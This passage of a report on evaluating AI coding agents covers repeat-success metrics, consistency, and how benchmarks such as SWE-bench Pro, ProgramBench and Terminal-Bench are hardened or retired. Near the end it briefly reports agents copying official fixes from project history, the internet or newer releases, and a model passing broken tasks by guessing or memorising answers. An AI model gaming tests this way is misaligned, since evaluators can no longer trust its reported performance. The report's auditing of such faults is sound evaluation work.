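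Real agents fall between these extremes. This table uses the ten runs of SWE-bench Verified by Bjarnason and colleagues and compares their measured pass^5 with the fifth power of the average score:

| Model and harness | One attempt | Fifth power | Measured pass^5 | Measured pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 10.3% | 49.1% | 76.2% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 0.5% | 15.5% | 52.9% |

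Estimating repeat success by multiplying the single-attempt success rate by itself gives far too low a figure for both agents, because each solves some tasks almost every time. The same thing happened on CORE-Bench in 2024, where Siegel and colleagues reported that their agent with GPT-4o solved 22.2% of the hardest tasks in one attempt and 8.9% in all three. Cubing 22.2% gives an estimate of only 1.1%.

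A different shortcut makes the figure too high. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as (c/n)^k, the observed success rate on a task raised to the power k. If an agent succeeds in four of five attempts, this gives a pass^5 of 33%, even though the only set of five attempts includes a failure. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, explain that the formula in effect reuses runs as if they were new attempts. They show that it overestimates pass^k on average, while the formula with C(c, k) does not.

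Rerunning tasks can show how an agent has improved. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on a benchmark of about 500 business tasks. The training raised its average success rate on all five kinds of task. In banking support, for example, the rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But pass@20 hardly changed while the pass^k estimates rose, which means the model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes.

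More reruns do not make up for having few tasks. In a simulation by Milletarì and Kundu with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the standard error of the average score was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too low for estimating how the agent will do on new tasks.

#### Consistency and dependability

An agent can have a low pass^k because it can't do the tasks or because it does them inconsistently. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. For each task with success rate p, they calculate (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

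Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Consistency was still low in the newest models, and a broader reliability score had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. The consistency formula may also contribute to this result. It gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every time, so the score is only useful alongside the success rate.

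Repeating an identical task may also overstate how dependable an agent will be in use, because customers phrase the same request in different ways. Many of the models did worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Evaluators who want to predict performance in use should vary the wording between attempts.

### Which measure suits which decision

Cost helps a buyer choose between tools that already succeed often enough, and it matters most for high-volume work. Some specialised harnesses offer hundredfold savings, which suggests that cost can justify a specialised tool even after a general-purpose agent has matched its pass rate. Cost is a poor measure of progress in ability because companies can change their prices at any time.

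Speed and proof length are more useful to people who build tools than to people who buy them. They let a developer see whether a new idea improves the result even when every version already passes. A buyer needs the improvement to matter in practice, for example by halving the running time of a weather model that runs every day.

Pass^k is useful for deciding whether an agent can work unattended. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if it issues refunds by itself. If a reliable automatic check can catch the failures before they do harm, pass@k and the cost of the extra attempts are the figures to compare.

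## Harder tasks and replacement benchmarks

Cost, speed and repeatability can separate systems that all pass, but they can't show what those systems are still unable to do. To find that out, an evaluator has to change the tasks. Benchmark makers have done this in four ways:

- taking away help that the original tasks provided
- holding some tasks back until scores are high
- writing larger and more varied tasks
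- replacing the benchmark with a new version

### Taking away help

VeruSAGE-Bench, the Rust proof benchmark, has a harder version called *no-lemma*. In 460 of the benchmark's 849 tasks, the human experts had used helper lemmas to break up a long proof. The ordinary version leaves the statements of these lemmas in the file, and the agent may use them without proving them. The no-lemma version deletes them, so the agent has to think of the intermediate steps, state them and prove them.

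Yang and colleagues ran a generic coding agent on both versions with their two strongest models. The table also gives the results for the hardest project, Anvil Controller.

| Tasks | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 tasks, with lemmas | 71% | 92% | 21 |
| The same 460, without lemmas | 57% | 87% | 30 |
| Anvil Controller, ordinary version (63 tasks) | 37% | 83% | 46 |
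| Anvil Controller, without lemmas (58 tasks) | 19% | 41% | 22 |

Deleting the lemmas widened the overall gap between Opus and Sonnet from 21 points to 30. Luck can't explain the gap, since Opus proved 137 no-lemma tasks that Sonnet didn't, and Sonnet proved only 2 that Opus didn't.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Sonnet depends more than Opus on the experts' lemmas. The wider gap between the models without the lemmas is weak evidence for this, because Opus started close to the ceiling. Opus's failure rate rose from 8% to 13%, a larger proportional increase than Sonnet's rise from 29% to 43%. On the logit scale, the gap hardly changed, from 1.55 with the lemmas to 1.62 without them. Deleting the lemmas mainly moved Opus away from the ceiling, which gives later models more room to improve.

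The gap shrank on Anvil Controller, which manages clusters of computers. To prove that a property of this software always holds, a person often has to find a stronger property that every step of the program preserves. Without lemmas to suggest these stronger properties, both models failed most of the tasks. Removing such help from a benchmark distinguishes between systems only if some of them can still solve the tasks.

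This method keeps the tasks and the grader the same, so the two versions are easy to compare. But deleting a lemma can make a task impossible if the lemma contained an axiom that cannot be proved from the rest of the file. Yang and colleagues tried not to delete such lemmas but acknowledge that they may have missed some. The harder version is also expensive to run. Opus cost an average of $52 per task, or about $24,000 for the whole set.

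The team also released VeruSAGE-Bench-Hard, which combines the 58 Anvil tasks without lemmas with 37 ordinary tasks that none of the tested systems had proved. The best system, Opus 4.5, proves 24 of the 95, or 25%. All 24 are Anvil tasks, since the other 37 were chosen because every system had failed them. Each system had only one attempt at each task, so the same systems might prove a few of the 37 on a rerun. A new model could therefore beat the older ones on these tasks by luck.

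The results on the no-lemma tasks show a difference in performance between two models. Yang and colleagues did not run their specialised tool on these tasks, so the results do not show whether specialised tools become useful again when the tasks get harder.

### Holding tasks back

Siegel and colleagues introduced CORE-Bench in September 2024 and held back a second set of papers until an agent passed 80%. Claude Code passed that threshold less than fifteen months after the benchmark's introduction.

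In June 2026, Nadgir and colleagues published results on CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), their audited set of 19 tasks, mostly from other fields. They built it from 30 tasks written at the same time as the original benchmark. Those 30 tasks are almost certainly the reserve set.

The new set was already saturated when it opened. Twelve versions of Codex, with different models and settings, each solved 16 to 19 of the tasks. Even GPT-5, which came out four months before the threshold was reached, solved 17. The one-sided audit probably raised these scores a little.

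The reserve set was still a useful check. If the high CORE-Bench scores had come from memorised answers or tuning to its particular papers, they should have fallen on unfamiliar papers from other fields. But a reserve set of about the same difficulty can't distinguish between systems that have already mastered the original, because that would require harder tasks.

The makers also planned to test agents on real papers at a large scale, but in June 2026 they reported a much smaller experiment with 20 papers. Five of the researchers each tried to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, using Codex for five papers and no generative AI for the other five. Working without Codex took 2.11 times as long. Five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the three-hour limit, while none of the assisted ones did. Codex did all the work in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions.

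This is good evidence that the agent saves time, although the participants were study authors who knew when they were using it. It does not show how many published papers an agent can reproduce, because the team had no verified answers to check the results against and chose only papers that needed less than 45 minutes of computing.

*RECLAIM* (2026) comes closer to answering that question, for machine-learning papers. It sorts papers by what their authors released:

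| Released by the authors | Best share of papers reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

These scores leave plenty of room for improvement, but the strongest overall agent that *RECLAIM* tested used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is well behind the leading models. The groups also contain different papers, so the missing material may not fully explain the decline from 41% to 15%.

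SWE-bench Pro, the harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, also has reserved tasks. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 731 public tasks, 276 from start-ups' private code, and 858 that Scale Labs keeps for later analysis. At launch, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public set and 14.9% on the private one. The drop is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. GPT-5 may have seen some of the public code in training, or the start-ups' code may be harder to work with. The 60-benchmark study found no advantage for private test sets, but it included only four of them.

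### Larger and more varied tasks

The public tasks in SWE-bench Pro cover several languages, not only Python, and an average solution in the benchmark changes 107 lines across four files. R&D World (2026) collected the companies' own scores for both benchmarks in June 2026:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
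| Gap (points) | 6.4 | 10.8 |

The gap between these two models is wider on Pro, but chance variation is also larger when scores are further from 100%. If both benchmarks had 500 tasks, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors on Verified and 4.0 on Pro. With Pro's actual 731 tasks it is 4.8, so Pro separates the models better mainly because it has more tasks.

Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark tries to avoid two weaknesses of benchmarks built from past bug fixes. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks as written from scratch, so the solutions were never part of a public project. Datacurve also wrote a checker for each task that tests the program's behaviour rather than requiring one particular solution. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, the solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro.

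DeepSWE also ranked two leading models differently from SWE-bench Pro. In DeepSWE's early results, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 58%, whereas Opus 4.8 had led by 10.6 points on Pro. Which company appears to be ahead can therefore depend on the choice of replacement benchmark. But the DeepSWE gap is only about 1.9 standard errors with 113 tasks, and the companies' Pro scores come from their own set-ups, so it is unclear whether the two benchmarks really disagree.

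ProgramBench tests whether an agent can write a whole program. The agent receives a finished command-line program, which it can run but not decompile, and a description of what the program does. It must then write source code for a program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from a small tool that runs a command when a file changes to FFmpeg, a large package for processing audio and video.

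Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) reports three measures for the leading models as of October 2026, all in the same simple harness:

| Model | Average share of tests passed | Programs passing at least 95% of tests | Programs passing every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.0% | 65.0% | 18.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.4% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85.3% | 46.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.7% | 41.0% | 2.5% |
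| Claude Fable 5.1 | 82.7% | 53.5% | 7.0% |

ProgramBench looks nearly saturated in the first column but almost unsolved in the last, which is the official score. Much of its apparent difficulty therefore comes from its strict scoring rule, which makes sense for someone who needs an exact replacement. The middle column is more informative for comparing these five models, because it spreads them over 24 points and depends less on a single missed test.

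Larger tasks also make it expensive to run enough of them. On each program, Opus 5.5 took almost two and a half hours and cost $68, so one full run cost about $13,600. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a benchmark with even longer tasks, such as rewriting the version-control program Git in another language. An agent can work on each task for up to 20 hours. With only 34 tasks, the standard error of a score could be as high as 8.6 points, even though each model attempts every task five times.

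### Replacing versions

Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, fixed 28 tasks from version 2.0. Version 3.0 is a harder replacement with tasks from seven fields.

Snorkel AI's *Coding benchmarks for real-world software engineering* lists version 2.1 as archived, with a top score of 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. Claude Opus 5 leads version 3.0 with 42.7%. Fable 5 scored 83.8% on the old version and 34.1% on the new one, so the new tasks are much harder.

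The top four models on version 3.0 span 10.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the top three on version 2.1. The 42.7% may already be out of date as a measure of what agents can do, because the top four do not include GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5, which both appear on Snorkel AI's other leaderboards.

### Scores that no longer compare

The top scores on version 3.0 are about half those on version 2.1, but that doesn't mean agents have become worse at command-line work. The benchmark's makers can relate the two sets of scores by running several of the same systems on both versions. Fable 5 already has results on both, but one system isn't enough, because a new version may be harder for some systems than for others.

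Keeping the old benchmark does not guarantee comparable scores either. CORE-Bench's developers note that corrections to its grading break the comparison with earlier scores. Tasks that use the live web can also change on their own, for example when a site adds a CAPTCHA.

Scores on a new benchmark may also depend heavily on who runs it. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting has at least four published scores:

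| Run by | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Terminus-2 | 50.5% |
| Center for AI Safety | Codex | 54.7% |
| OpenAI | not stated | 57.7% |
| Scale Labs | mini-SWE-agent | 59.1% |

The first three figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The 8.6-point range is almost as large as the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

Changes in test conditions also make progress harder to measure. At launch, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was GPT-5's 23.3%. Scale Labs has since relaxed its limits on cost and the number of steps for most models, and it now lists a score of 41.8% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. As much as a third of the later rise to 80.3% may therefore have come from the test conditions rather than better models.

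### New tasks, new faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. It later withdrew the recommendation, and Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) gives the date as 8 July.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. Codex agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken tasks. A separate review of the flagged tasks by five software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken.

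Many of the faults are of the same kind OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified. In an example from The Decoder, the description specifies one space, but the hidden test requires two. Other tests are too weak and pass incomplete work.

Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, which means it failed about 144 tasks. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 56 of them. Weak tests can explain only about 30 of those passes. For the rest, the model must have guessed or remembered what the tasks required, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

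OpenAI had an interest in the result, because its GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Pro, almost 22 points behind Mythos 5. But the engineers' reviews are substantial evidence. The true number of faults could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

The Center for AI Safety found that in some harnesses, an agent could copy the official fix from the project's stored history or from the internet. The Center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub before running its own tests, but warns that other copies of the benchmark may still have the problem. Senior SWE-bench, another new benchmark, dropped five tasks from its score after agents copied fixes from newer releases of the software.

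### How quickly the room disappears

These are early and later high scores on recent benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 21.5% | 95.5%, after regrading | 15 months |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, then 2.1 | 59.3% | 88.0% | 7 months |
| DeepSWE | 70% | 79.0% | 4 months |
| ProgramBench, at least 95% of tests | 3% | 65.0% | 4 months |
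| ProgramBench, every test | 0% | 18.5% | 4 months |

TechInformed reported the earlier Terminal-Bench score for Opus 4.5 at the model's release. The DeepSWE scores come from different grading set-ups because Datacurve revised the benchmark in June 2026. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists the 79.0% score, which is Meta's own figure for its model.

On both SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2, the share of failed tasks halved about every four months. At that rate, the top score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 would rise from 43% to 87% in about nine months. This estimate is rough because part of the earlier gains came from changes to the set-up and repairs to the tasks.

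Some benchmarks have saturated faster. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported in August 2026 that Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times the next best result. In this test, agents must work out the rules of unfamiliar games. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, although the two figures may come from different set-ups.

A low starting score does not guarantee that a benchmark will remain useful for long. Scores on DeepSWE started at 70% and rose 9 points in four months, while scores on ProgramBench's 95% measure started at 3% and rose 62 points. When many tasks are just beyond what the best systems can do, one improvement can allow the systems to solve many of them at once.

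### Rules for retirement

A benchmark's makers can decide at the start when they will stop relying on its pass rate and what they will do next, as CORE-Bench's makers did with their 80% threshold. The main advantage is that nobody can time the decision to suit a particular result. When a company abandons a benchmark that its competitor leads, readers have to ask whether it did so because of the benchmark's faults or because of the ranking. Deciding early also gives the makers time to prepare harder tasks.

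CORE-Bench shows how a simple threshold can fail. Grading errors held Opus 4.5 to 78%, so the 80% rule took effect only because an outsider noticed them. It would be safer to audit the tasks when scores reach perhaps 60%, and then set the retirement threshold relative to the ceiling found in the audit.

The threshold should also depend on what people use the benchmark for. If they use it to compare specialised tools, the makers could retire it once a plain baseline has caught up with the best tool. If they use it to rank models, the makers could wait until the top systems are tied in a task-by-task comparison over several runs.

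Nadgir and colleagues object to the practice of retiring a benchmark and replacing it with a harder one. They argue that this serves developers who compete on accuracy better than it serves people choosing an agent. On the corrected CORE-Bench, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 both reached 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less. Users could not have learned from a harder benchmark which was the better choice for work that both can already do.

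The old tasks are worth keeping to measure cost and reliability, but harder ones are also needed because results on solved tasks are a poor guide to work that agents still fail. A retirement rule can allow for both if the benchmark's makers stop ranking agents by pass rate but continue to report cost and how often agents succeed on repeated runs of the same tasks.
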